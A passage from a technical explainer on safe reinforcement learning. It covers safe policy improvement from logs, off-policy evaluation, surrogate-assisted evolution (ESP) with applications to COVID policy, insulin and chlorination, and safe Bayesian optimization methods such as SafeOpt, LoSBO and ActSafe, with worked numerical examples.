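| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Old probability | SPIBB | Cautious variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best, but that estimate is based on too few records, so the probability of choosing it doesn't rise. The variant may also reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action that looks bad. The variant has no safety proof, but it usually did better in the experiments.

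Laroche and colleagues first used a 25-square grid on which the old policy scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They generated datasets of 10 to 10,000 trials and repeated the experiment 100,000 times. An ordinary learner improved on the old policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs were very poor, sometimes even with large datasets. The old policy took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset contained only one or two examples of them, and a lucky result made those actions look excellent. The SPIBB variant stayed above the old policy even in its worst 1% of runs.

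They also combined SPIBB with DQN on a simulated helicopter, using 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. Ordinary DQN did worse than the old policy on average, and its worst 10% of runs had the lowest possible score. With a threshold of 8 or more, SPIBB-DQN beat the old policy on average and in the worst 10% of runs. On randomly generated tasks with a poor old policy, however, SPIBB's caution made it improve more slowly than the ordinary learner when datasets were small.

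The experiments are better evidence for SPIBB than its theorem is. On the grid, the theorem would require about 8 million records of every action in every square to guarantee with 95% confidence that the new policy loses at most 0.1. At the threshold of 20 used in some tests, it permits a loss of more than 100, although returns on the task run only from 0 to 1. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also calls the amount of data needed for such guarantees substantial, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) tries to reduce it by using known structure in the task.

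SPIBB needs the old policy's probabilities, which are unknown when a human operator made the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimated these probabilities from the records, with little loss of performance.

### How reliable policy selection is now

Many evaluators now use *fitted Q-evaluation*, which learns the new policy's action values from recorded steps. It works like DQN, but its targets use the new policy's next action instead of the best one. The method avoids long products of weights, but its accuracy depends heavily on the log. Rhee cites a study by Tang and Wiens in which the method's ranking of policies had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ranking. In an experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the correlation was −0.33 with a log from the incumbent policy,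 −0.04 with a log from one policy that randomised over all actions, and 0.70 with a log from a mixture of past policies.

Randomising each action was not enough because the best policy spent 75% of its time in states that the randomised log had hardly reached. With the mixed log, that share was zero, and the reward lost by choosing the wrong policy fell from 0.21 to 0.04. An engineer with records from several different controllers can therefore judge a new policy much more reliably than one with a longer log from a single controller. However, a company that needs varied data for accurate estimates also wants to avoid too many random actions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) studies how to choose a data-gathering policy that balances these aims.

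Evaluators also have no simple way to check their estimates. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that the alternatives to importance sampling have settings that must be tuned, and a log contains no trials of the new policy to tune them against. Checking predictions one step at a time doesn't solve this, because the environment's randomness adds to the measured error by an amount that differs between predictors. In *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) instead compare candidate predictors with one another. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, their method often chose better than the one Liu and colleagues had proposed, and on a second benchmark it did about as well. But it can only pick the best of the candidates, which may all be poor.

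Judging policies from past records remains difficult even when the decisions are simpler. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studied one-step choices about whom to treat and found that predictors identified the best policy more often than importance weighting did. The predictors' advantage was less clear when measured by the reward lost through wrong choices, and with seven candidate policies, weighting did slightly better on that measure.

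Rhee's stroke study shows how a statistically convincing result can still be wrong. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the learned policy's value to be 0.0101 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.0002). But the reward was based on the patients' condition after three months, which depends heavily on how ill they were at the start. After Rhee subtracted the part of the outcome that their initial condition predicted, the advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. The correction may have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, but that is too little to explain the fall. The learning algorithm's own value estimates were much worse, 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

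On this evidence, logs are a sound basis for rejecting weak candidates and approving small changes to a policy, but not for approving a very different policy on a machine that one trial could destroy.

### Harms that the old policy never came near

Suppose the old controller has run 3,000 trials without hitting the steel stop. We can then be 95% confident that its collision rate is below about 0.1% per trial. If those trials give an effective sample size of only 30 for a new policy, by the same reasoning we can only conclude that the new policy's rate is below about 10%, and that figure is itself a rough guide.

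If the old policy never took the dangerous action, importance sampling can underestimate the new policy's risk. Suppose the old policy always pushes gently, while the new one pushes at full force in 10% of one-step trials and hits the stop each time it does. Each gentle push in the log has a weight of 0.9, and none of them caused a collision, so the estimated collision rate is zero.

Estimating the share of safe trials instead gives 0.9, because the missing 10% counts as unsafe. Thomas and colleagues scale returns to between 0 and 1, which gives their bounds the same protection, because missing actions can then only lower the estimate. Weighted importance sampling removes this protection by rescaling the 0.9 to 1.

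SPIBB would keep the full-force push at its old probability of zero. That prevents the collision, but it would also rule out the push if it were harmless and better. To find out which is true, the engineer needs a real trial or knowledge from outside the log about what harder pushes do.

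## How does a surrogate model screen policies before a real trial?

An engineer with records of past trials can fit a predictor to them, test thousands of candidate policies on the predictor, and run only the best few on the real machine. This predictor is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the real environment. Screening can greatly reduce the number of real trials, but it does less to make each remaining trial safer, because the surrogate usually has to learn about failures from records of past failures.

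Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription (ESP), a method developed by researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin, shows both effects. *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription* (Francon, Gonzalez et al., 2020) describes ESP and compares it with DQN and PPO.

### Evolution with fewer real trials

An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of policies, keeps the best ones and makes new policies by combining and slightly changing them. By default, ESP evolves 100 small neural networks. It copies the best 10 unchanged into the next generation and breeds the rest of that generation from the best 20. Each new network takes each weight at random from one of two parents, and ESP then multiplies about 10% of the weights by random numbers close to 1.

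Evolution needs only a score for each policy, so nobody has to know the best action in any situation. It can also optimize for several goals at once, producing a set of policies with different trade-offs for a person to choose from. But it requires many trials. Testing 100 policies in each of 100 generations takes at least 10,000 trials, and many of those policies are bad. Surrogate-assisted evolution, an idea from the 1980s, replaces most of these trials with predictions. Engineers have used it to design turbine blades and proteins.

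### The Predictor and the Prescriptor

ESP uses two models. The *Predictor*, which is the surrogate, takes a context (the situation at hand) and an action and predicts the outcomes. The *Prescriptor*, which is the policy, takes a context and outputs an action. In medicine, the context might describe a patient, the action might be a drug, and the outcomes might be recovery, side effects and cost.

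The Predictor can be any model that learns from examples. Francon and colleagues used neural networks and a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Training the Predictor is straightforward because the records contain the outcomes it has to predict. The records don't contain the best action for each context, so the algorithm uses evolution to search for a good Prescriptor.

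The method has one form for single decisions and another for tasks such as cart-pole, where each action affects the next situation:

| Step | Single decisions | Sequences of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train the Predictor on past decisions and their outcomes | Run the best Prescriptors in the real environment |
| 2 | Evolve Prescriptors, using the Predictor to score them | Record the discounted return that followed each action |
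| 3 | Apply the best Prescriptor in the real world | Train the Predictor on the recorded returns |
| 4 | Add the new results to the records | Evolve Prescriptors, using the Predictor to score them |
| 5 | Repeat | Repeat |

The sequential form starts with real trials of random behaviour because Francon and colleagues assumed there were no existing records. In later rounds, the algorithm usually runs several of the best policies, called elites, to make the data more varied. Each round of evolution continues with the previous round's population, and the policy with the best real score so far always stays among the parents.

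### How a candidate gets its score

To score a candidate π, the algorithm goes through n recorded states, computes the action the candidate would take in each, and averages the Predictor's estimates of the return:

score(π) = (1/n) Σ Predictor(sᵢ, π(sᵢ))

Suppose the records contain three cart-pole states. When the pole leans left, the predicted return is 0.2 for a left push and −0.7 for a right push. When the pole is upright, it is 0.1 for either push. When the pole leans right, it is −0.6 for a left push and 0.3 for a right push. A candidate policy that pushes towards the lean, and in either direction when the pole is upright, has an average predicted return of (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2. A candidate that always pushes left averages (0.2 + 0.1 − 0.6)/3 = −0.1, so the algorithm can reject it without moving the cart.

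Scoring a candidate policy takes little computation because the algorithm only checks what the candidate would do in states that earlier policies reached, instead of simulating a whole episode.

The quality of the score also depends on how the designer defines the returns. In the cart-pole experiment, each step earned 1 point except the last, which earned 2,000 for success or −2,000 for failure, and the discount factor was 0.9. An action 10 steps before a fall has a return of about −691, one 30 steps before has about −75, and one more than 50 steps before has a small positive return. The returns therefore clearly indicate a coming fall only over the last 30 steps or so, which is 0.6 seconds at 50 decisions a second.

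### A budget of 825 episodes

The cart-pole experiment used 50 candidates and up to 160 generations. Its "real" episodes are runs of the cart-pole software, not surrogate predictions.

Direct evolution scores every candidate by running it, and it used five episodes for each. With 50 candidates per generation, 160 generations would take 40,000 real episodes. ESP ran only the five elites, for five episodes each, once every five generations, which comes to 800 episodes over 32 rounds. Five random agents had also played five episodes each at the start, so ESP used 825 real episodes in total, about 2% of what direct evolution would need for the same number of generations.

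The number of real episodes saved depends on how often the algorithm returns to the real task. Testing the elites on the real task every ten generations would cut the real episodes from 800 to 400, but evolution would rely on each Predictor for twice as long before correction. Direct evolution would complete only three generations with 800 episodes.

The budget of 825 trials excludes the episodes that Francon and colleagues ran to measure the top policy's performance for their graphs. Each measurement took 100 episodes, which adds 3,200 if they measured in all 32 rounds. These episodes did not affect learning, but an engineer who wanted equally precise measurements on a physical rig would need far more than 825 trials.

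### Three experiments

The simplest task had only one action per episode. The context C and the action A were numbers between −10 and 10, and the outcome was −|A − 3 sin(C/2)|. The best action was therefore 3 sin(C/2), and the outcome dropped by 1 for each unit of distance from it. A random action missed by about 5.2 on average.

ESP started with ten random actions, then repeatedly trained the Predictor, evolved policies for 20 generations and tried the best one for a single episode. It found the wave pattern within 50 episodes and was almost exactly optimal by 125. PPO and direct evolution were still far from optimal after 1,000 episodes, and neither had matched ESP after 3,000. Each method was run ten times.

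ESP outperformed direct evolution partly because it evolved policies on the surrogate, completing 2,300 generations by episode 125. Direct evolution used 100 real episodes per generation, so it completed only ten generations in 1,000 episodes. It also evaluated each policy on a single random context, which let bad policies win by luck.

In Francon and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, ESP learned significantly faster than direct evolution, PPO and an improved version of DQN. Its results varied much less from run to run after the early stage, and its average regret was lower throughout training.

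The comparison may overstate ESP's advantage somewhat. Francon and colleagues tuned how often PPO updated its policy but otherwise used recommended default settings for PPO and DQN. They also describe the 2,000-point bonus and penalty only as part of ESP's setup. If PPO and DQN learned from the usual 1 point per step, some of ESP's advantage may come from a clearer signal about failure.

The last experiment used *Flappy Bird*, a game in which the player steers a flapping bird through gaps between pipes. A policy solved the game if it completed ten two-minute episodes without a collision. The Predictor was a random forest, and the ten best policies in each generation played ten real episodes each. ESP solved the game after about 80,000 episodes. Direct evolution settled on a worse policy and never solved the game, even with about ten times as many episodes.

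Extra generations don't explain this result. ESP needed about 800 generations, at 100 real episodes per generation. Direct evolution had to run all 100 candidates in each generation, which would take 1,000 episodes at ten per candidate. With ten times as many total episodes as ESP, it would therefore complete about the same number of generations.

### Why a rough surrogate can help the search

Francon and colleagues think ESP probably succeeded at *Flappy Bird* because the surrogate made the search easier. In the real game, a tiny change in a policy can turn success into failure, so most small improvements to a bad policy don't raise its score. A surrogate fitted to limited data tends to smooth out these jumps.

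Suppose a cart-pole policy scores 200 if its hardest push is at most 5 newtons and 20 otherwise. Policies whose hardest pushes are 7, 8 and 9 newtons all score 20, so selecting by score doesn't favour the 7-newton policy. A surrogate might predict scores of 60, 45 and 30 for them. These predictions are wrong, but they rank gentler policies higher and so lead evolution towards the policies that score 200.

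The surrogate also changes after every round. A policy that survives for many generations has to score well on many different Predictors, and their individual errors partly cancel out. In the wave task from the textbook chapter *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, the top policy already followed the correct wave by 75 episodes, although the actions that the current Predictor scored highest still formed an irregular line.

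According to the chapter, an untrained surrogate can also provide easy practice. In a version of *Flappy Bird*, the Predictor forecast the game's next state. It initially placed the first gap close to the bird. As it learned, it spread the gaps out and then varied their height, so the game gradually became harder for the policies.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the effect. A direct test would be to run ordinary evolution on a smoothed version of the real scores and check whether it solves the game.

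The smoothed slope helps evolution find good policies, but it also hides the exact point at which they become dangerous. In the cart-pole example, the surrogate might predict a score of 150 for a push of 5.5 newtons when the real score is 20.

### Does lower regret mean safer trials?

Francon and colleagues argue that ESP is safer than DQN and PPO because a policy has to do well on the surrogate before it gets a real trial. Their evidence is that ESP had lower regret. Regret is a fair measure of how well the policies performed during learning, but it doesn't count accidents. For example, of the two invented learners on the cart-pole rig, the cautious one had lower regret than the bold one but went over budget in more trials.

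The experiments' stopping rules show that ESP can fail many times. A cart-pole run ended early if an elite averaged a perfect 200 over its five episodes. In a run that used all 32 rounds, each of the five elites must therefore have failed at least once in each of the first 31 rounds, for a total of at least 155 failures, not counting the random agents. In *Flappy Bird*, no policy completed its ten episodes without a collision until the game was solved, so ESP had at least about 8,000 collisions before then. By the same reasoning, direct evolution had at least ten times as many.

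All of these accidents happened in software. On a physical rig, the first accidents could happen before any screening, because random agents collect the initial data. A company with good records can avoid this by starting with those records instead, as the single-decision form of ESP does, but they may contain no failures for the surrogate to learn from.

The recorded states and returns also come from old policies. If an old policy corrected a risky action afterwards, the action looks safe, even for a candidate policy that would never make the correction.

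Suppose 99 of 100 recorded states are in the middle of the track. A hard push to the right there has a return of 10, because the old controller always braked afterwards, and a gentle push has a return of 9. In the remaining state, near the steel stop, a hard push to the right has a return of −50 and braking has a return of 9. A candidate that always pushes hard to the right scores (99 × 10 − 50)/100 = 9.4, while one that pushes gently and brakes near the stop scores 9. The surrogate ranks the first candidate higher, although it drives the cart into the stop in every trial. This ranking would be wrong even if all the Predictor's estimates were correct for the old policy.

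### Real trials, human review and uncertainty

Francon and colleagues acknowledge that a surrogate can mislead evolution, and they mainly address this by alternating between the surrogate and the real task. In the example, the elites would hit the stop, the crashes would enter the records, and the next Predictor would give hard pushes a lower value. This corrects the surrogate only after the crashes happen, which is acceptable in a video game but not for a machine that one crash could destroy.

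Another suggestion is to treat the Prescriptor's output as advice that a person can change before acting on it. The outcome is recorded either way, so the system can learn from the person's corrections. This suits decisions that people make once a day, such as how to allocate a budget. A person can't review 50 pushes a second but could examine a policy before its first trial.

A policy is easier to review if people can read it. In *Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2025) evolved policies as short lists of if-then rules instead of neural networks. On a diabetes dataset, the best policy reached 99% for both avoiding readmission and sending patients home, compared with 60% and 78% in the historical data. One of its rules depended on the patient's race, and because the rule was visible, clinicians could examine or remove it. Shahrzad and Miikkulainen say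 the approach has "low on-line risk", but these results come from past records, so they don't show how patients would fare under the policy.

Francon and colleagues also propose adding confidence intervals to the Predictor's estimates with a method called RIO, so that a person could reject a policy with a high but very uncertain score. They did not test this extension in the three experiments.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, criticised ESP for updating policies only on predicted scores, which could send evolution in the wrong direction. They instead tested two ways of mixing predicted and real scores in algorithms that combine evolution with model-free learning. One used the surrogate for a random 60% of generations. The other used it to narrow 20 candidates to nine, added the best policy found so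 far, and ran all ten for real before choosing parents.

On a simulated two-legged walker, the original algorithm took 3.57 million steps to reach a score of 2,000. Using the surrogate for some generations cut this to 0.77 million, and narrowing the candidates first cut it to 0.51 million. But when Wang and colleagues added the surrogate to a second algorithm on a swimming task, the number of steps rose from 0.74 million to 1.49 million with the first approach and 3.57 million with the second.

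They also found that keeping the policy with the best real score was essential. Without this, performance improved at first and then dropped sharply. ESP already has a similar safeguard, so their criticism applies more to how it chooses the other parents.

Wang and colleagues also checked how accurately the surrogate ranked policies on two tasks. Its rankings were relatively inaccurate at the start of training and improved later. This is a drawback for safety because screening is least reliable when the population contains the most untrained policies.

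### School closures, insulin and drinking water

ESP was later used for decisions with much more serious consequences than a dropped pole, but in most of these uses the policy never controlled anything real.

Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020), in *From Prediction to Prescription*, used data from many countries to predict how COVID-19 restrictions would affect infections. They then evolved policies with different trade-offs between case numbers and the severity of restrictions. They said the best policy had not been applied in the real world because governments had not yet included the system in their decisions.

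According to *Neuroevolution of Behavior*, officials later used the system to inform a few real decisions, including school openings in Iceland in autumn 2021. The system was much less successful with the omicron variant, which spread worldwide before the models could learn from the first countries it reached. Older data had also become misleading because people no longer followed restrictions in the same way.

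A policy can score well on an accurate surrogate and still be dangerous, as a medical application shows. In *Optimizing the Design of an Artificial Pancreas to Improve Diabetes Management*, Khanna, Francon and Miikkulainen (2024) used 729 hourly records from one patient with type 1 diabetes. A random forest predicted how far the patient's blood glucose would be from its target an hour later. The evolved policies chose how much carbohydrate the patient should eat, how much insulin a pump should deliver continuously, and how much to inject.

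On held-out records, the average prediction error was 0.54, compared with an average glucose deviation of 29. Predicted glucose levels were better under the policies than under the patient's actual treatment, and the policies needed less injected insulin. But they achieved this by recommending no carbohydrate and a much higher rate of pumped insulin. Khanna and colleagues explain that this worked because the score covered only the next hour, when the lack of food would not yet cause a significant drop in glucose. They call it a creative short-term solution and expect a longer evaluation to produce different strategies. A patient who followed such a policy for a day could develop dangerously low blood sugar.

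A second experiment allowed injections of up to 200 units, although the largest in the records was 28. The predicted results improved further, but they are weak evidence. Random forests extrapolate poorly, as the textbook chapter points out in another context, and the held-out records tested the model only on doses the patient had taken. A chat interface built on the same models gave 292 grams as the best carbohydrate intake for the hour, more than twice the highest amount in the records. Nobody treated a patient with any of these policies.

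Two studies of water chlorination also stayed in simulation. Operators add chlorine to drinking water to kill microbes, but too much is harmful, and experiments on a working network would put its users at risk. In *Leveraging Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription in Multi-Objective Chlorination Control Systems*, Monsia, Francon and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of ESP for a 2025 competition. They optimised two of the competition's five goals: keeping chlorine within limits and using less of it. Violations of the limits barely differed between the final policies, and the team concluded there was "little, if any learning" on that goal.

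The surrogate in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) predicted the next chlorine levels and water flows instead of a score, so a candidate policy could control a simulated network over many steps. This avoids the problem of judging a policy only in states that other policies reached. EPANET, an established simulator that was too slow to test every candidate, stood in for the real network.

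They evolved controllers for five chlorine stations and tested them on a three-day scenario that they had not used in training. Lower numbers are better in every column:

| Controller | Limit violations | Unevenness across the network | Abruptness of dosing | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dose, 0.3 mg/L | 0.114 | 0.194 | – | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Constant dose, 250 mg/L | 0.840 | 8.915 | – | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |
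| PPO | 0.114 | 0.195 | 3.658 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, one combined score | 0.113 | 0.195 | 0.452 | 3,456 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, separate goals added gradually | 0.463 | 5.180 | 6.852 | 484,300 | 3.627 |

The controller in the last row used less than half as much chlorine as the constant dose of 250 mg/L and had 45% fewer limit violations, with almost the same infection risk. Monsia and colleagues say their method outperforms PPO, but PPO did better on four of the five measures. It did so by adding almost no chlorine, which left the infection risk 42% higher than with the evolved controller.

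The surrogate doesn't seem to explain the difference. Evolution on a single combined score collapsed to the same tiny doses as PPO, so the improvement probably came from treating the goals separately. After further training, the surrogate's predictions became much smoother than the true chlorine levels, which the researchers interpret as the same helpful smoothing that Francon and colleagues described. However, when a controller has to keep chlorine below a limit, a surrogate that leaves out the peaks can hide violations.

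### Judging imagined behaviour

A person who saw the pancreas policy recommend no food all day would probably reject it. ReQueST, a method developed by researchers at Berkeley and DeepMind, uses this kind of judgement before the agent acts. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained a model to generate imagined behaviour, including behaviour that it expected to be very good or very bad. They then used labels of "good", "neutral" or "unsafe" to train a second model to predict rewards. In a simple navigation task, the resulting agent never entered a trap, while agents trained on labels of real behaviour failed 75% of the time. However, a program supplied the labels, and the first model learned from random exploration, which could itself be unsafe. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and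 colleagues (2022) used people for both the labelling and the exploration. Contractors spent 160 hours carefully exploring a simulated 3D arena and 10 hours rating imagined clips. In an apple-collecting task beside a cliff edge, this led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than model-free learning, and all the falls during training were the contractors' own mistakes. The agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent collected all three, but only after more than 900 falls even in the best case. ReQueST needs people who can explore safely and recognise danger, and it works best when there are warning signs, which are almost absent when, for example, a robot is about to drop a porcelain cup onto a stone floor.

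## How can a surrogate's uncertainty be used to keep every trial safe?

ESP gives a policy a real trial if its predicted score is high, however little data supports the prediction. A more cautious rule is to run a policy only if the worst outcome in the model's plausible range is acceptable. This rule can keep every trial safe, including the first, as long as the true outcome falls within that range. For some statistical models there are proofs that it does, but the proofs depend on constants that engineers usually don't know.

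### Predictions with error bars

Most of these proofs use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and an uncertainty for every point of an unknown function. Its main ingredient is the *kernel*, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points are related. A common choice is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here s is how far the function typically strays from the value expected before any data. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the relation fades with distance. After one exact measurement y, the prediction μ and uncertainty σ at a distance D from it are

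μ = m + ρ(y − m),  σ = s√(1 − ρ²),  with ρ = exp(−D² / (2ℓ²))

where m is the value expected beforehand. At the measured point, ρ is 1 and the uncertainty is zero. Far away, ρ approaches 0 and the prediction returns to m. With more measurements the formulas become matrix equations, and the time needed to solve them grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

Suppose an engineer is tuning the controller of the cart-pole rig. The only setting is the gain, which determines how hard the motor pushes for each degree of tilt, and the candidates are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Any trial that scores below 200 counts as unsafe. The engineer takes m = 200, s = 100 and ℓ = 2, and a first trial at gain 1 scores 320. Ignoring measurement noise, the model gives these ranges of two uncertainties either side of the prediction:

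| Gain | Prediction | Uncertainty | Plausible scores | Safe to try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 0 | 320 | Yes |
| 2 | 306 | 47 | 212 to 400 | Yes |
| 3 | 273 | 80 | 114 to 432 | No |
| 4 | 239 | 95 | 50 to 428 | No |

An optimiser that ignored safety might try gain 3, which has the highest plausible score. A safe one has to try gain 2 first.

### One round of SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm that made this idea popular, in 2015. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe the loop that it and its many variants share:

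1. Compute a lower bound μ − βσ and an upper bound μ + βσ for every setting, where β is a safety multiplier (2 in the table).
2. Put a setting in the safe set if the bounds show that it meets the threshold.
3. Within the safe set, mark the settings that could be the best, and those where a good result could enlarge the safe set.
4. Run the marked setting with the widest range, and update the model.

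Suppose the algorithm in the example runs gain 2 and scores 360. The plausible range for gain 3 is now 299 to 417, so gain 3 joins the safe set. The range for gain 4 is 186 to 449, and its lower end is 14 points below the threshold. The next trial uses gain 3, which might beat 360 and might also bring gain 4 into the safe set. If gain 3's upper bound were only 350, it could not be the best setting, but SafeOpt could still run it to learn about gain 4.

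The original algorithm also uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a limit on how much the score can change per unit of gain, to work out which neighbours of a safe setting are safe too. If all the constants are right, SafeOpt finds the best setting it can reach safely and, with a probability the user chooses, never tries an unsafe one.

### Quadrotors and robot arms

SafeOpt suits machines that already have a working controller with a few numbers to tune. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause used it in 2016 to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small four-rotor helicopter. The algorithm started from settings with which the quadrotor flew safely but badly, and improved them in flight without human intervention.

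The original SafeOpt treats a setting as safe if its performance score is high enough. This doesn't suit every robot, because an aggressive controller may track its path closely while demanding more from the motors than they can deliver. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), by the same three researchers, gives each safety limit its own function, separate from performance. A new setting has to satisfy every limit before the quadrotor tries it. The researchers prove that, on a finite set of settings, the algorithm eventually explores everything it can reach in small safe steps.

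SafeOpt can't reach safe settings that lie beyond an unsafe gap. If gains 1 to 3 and 6 to 8 are safe but 4 and 5 are not, a search that starts in the first group never gets to 6, even if 6 is the best. GoSafeOpt, which Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues published in 2023, can cross such gaps. It tries a setting outside the safe set while monitoring the machine's state, and switches to a setting known to be safe before the state becomes dangerous. They tested it on a physical robot arm. The switch has to happen while a known setting can still recover, so the method would not help with a failure that happens too fast to switch.

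*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) describes this family of methods as remarkably sample-efficient on real systems but limited to simple policies with few parameters. One reason for the limit is that most versions check every setting on a grid. With 20 values per parameter, three parameters give 8,000 settings and eight give 25.6 billion. A neural-network policy has thousands of parameters or more. The methods also treat a whole trial as a single measurement, so they don't use what the machine did at each step.

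### The constants nobody knows

The guarantee depends on the multiplier β being large enough. One bound that researchers commonly use for the purpose is

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where R describes the size of the measurement noise and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Here γ is not the discount factor but the *maximum information gain*, the most that the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. B is an upper limit on the function's *norm*, a single number for how large and how jagged the function is, judged by the chosen kernel.

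As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced this bound with a rule of thumb. The original 2015 experiments appear to have done so too. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, say that β is usually set to 2 or another constant, which voids the guarantee. In their numerical experiments, such shortcuts led to significant violations of the bounds even under fairly benign conditions.

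In the example, the safety guarantee depends heavily on these numbers. Without noise, β equals B, so a value of 2 is enough only if the norm is at most 2. If the norm is 4, the lower bound for gain 2 falls from 212 to 118, and SafeOpt's first step is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Shortening the length scale ℓ from 2 to 1 while keeping β at 2 has a similar effect, lowering the bound to 114. The single score of 320 at gain 1 fits all of these assumptions equally well, so it can't show which are correct.

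Fiedler and colleagues solved part of the problem with Real-β-SafeOpt, a version of SafeOpt that uses a more recent bound. This bound is easy to compute and often not much wider than the rules of thumb. In their experiments, the algorithm stayed safe when given a correct limit on the norm but caused significant violations when given an incorrect one. They know of no way to derive a correct limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

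Their alternative, LoSBO, doesn't need the norm for safety. It relies only on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After a measurement y, a setting at distance D is safe if

y − E − L·D ≥ threshold

Take L = 100 points per unit of gain and E = 10. After a score of 320 at gain 1, the score at gain 2 must be at least 210, so LoSBO allows it. The lower bound at gain 3 is only 110, so LoSBO does not allow that setting yet. The Gaussian process still helps choose among the permitted settings, but an error in it can now waste trials without making them unsafe. In tests on synthetic functions, LoSBO performed very well compared with other versions of SafeOpt. A related algorithm, LoS-GP-UCB, works without the grid and can handle a moderate number of parameters.

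This is an improvement because engineers can sometimes derive a Lipschitz constant L from physics or a detailed simulator, but are much less likely to know the norm of an unknown function. Someone still has to supply L, though, and too low a value makes unsafe settings look safe. Estimating L from earlier trials doesn't remove this danger, because those trials covered only settings where the function changes slowly.

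### Planning with a model that knows its limits

A surrogate that predicts next states can use every step of a trial as data, and it can assess policies with any number of parameters. PILCO (Deisenroth and Rasmussen, 2011) trains a Gaussian process to predict the next state and improves the policy inside that model. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2019) added a safety check in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*. Before each real trial, their algorithm uses the model to estimate the probability that the policy will break a limit on the states. If the probability is too high, the algorithm gives safety more weight and optimises again instead of running the policy.

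Suppose the designer allows a 5% risk per trial. A policy with a predicted risk of 12% is run only in the model, while a revised policy at 3% is tried on the real system. The risks still add up, because 40 independent trials at 3% have a 70% chance of producing at least one violation. The risk estimate can also be inaccurate, because the model approximates the spread of possible states at each step with a bell curve. That works poorly if, for example, the cart either stops in time or hits the end of the track.

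ActSafe, the algorithm of As and colleagues, uses a set of plausible models and allows a policy to run only if it stays within the cost budget under the model that predicts the highest cost. In the first of two stages, it ignores the task and picks the permitted policy that visits the states with the most uncertainty. In the second, it pursues reward, scoring each permitted policy by the most favourable plausible model.

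Here is an invented case for the practical version of the rule, with a budget of 25 and three plausible models:

| Policy | Predicted costs | Worst cost | Uncertainty | First stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 11, 12 | 12 | Low | Permitted, but teaches little |
| B | 14, 18, 22 | 22 | High | Runs |
| C | 12, 17, 40 | 40 | Highest | Not permitted |

Policy C's average predicted cost is 23, which is within the budget, but one plausible model predicts a cost of 40, which is over budget, so policy C can't run yet. After the trial of policy B, the three models might predict costs of 13, 16 and 19 for policy C. These are all within the budget, so policy C could then run.

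As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode has an expected cost within the budget. They also prove that after enough episodes the algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach safely, although the number of episodes in the theorem grows with at least the sixth power of episode length. The designer has to supply at least one safe starting policy, a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the norm.

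Using Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a cart-pole, for ten episodes without any safety violations. A version that planned with the average model was unsafe, and so was an exploration method that ignored the safety constraint. Because it planned pessimistically, ActSafe ended with a lower reward than either of them.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues' method, ActSafe, replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks. They first let the agent collect data for 200,000 steps without penalising unsafe behaviour, because networks with random initial weights can't judge safety. In the Safety Gym tasks, ActSafe then had significantly fewer violations than the methods it was compared with. The warm-up made up less than 5% of all the data, but on a robot making 50 decisions a second it would mean more than an hour of unprotected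 trials.

### SOOPER: act freely while the fallback can still save the trial

ActSafe's first stage can waste many trials on behaviour unrelated to the task. SOOPER, which Wendl and colleagues presented in January 2026, explores and pursues reward at the same time. It needs a *fallback policy*, a cautious policy that already meets the budget. The designer can train one in a simulator or from old records, with extra caution to allow for differences between the training data and the real machine.

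The learner controls the machine for as long as the fallback could still finish the trial within the budget. Before each action, the algorithm computes

Φ = (cost so far) + γᵗ Q(s, a)

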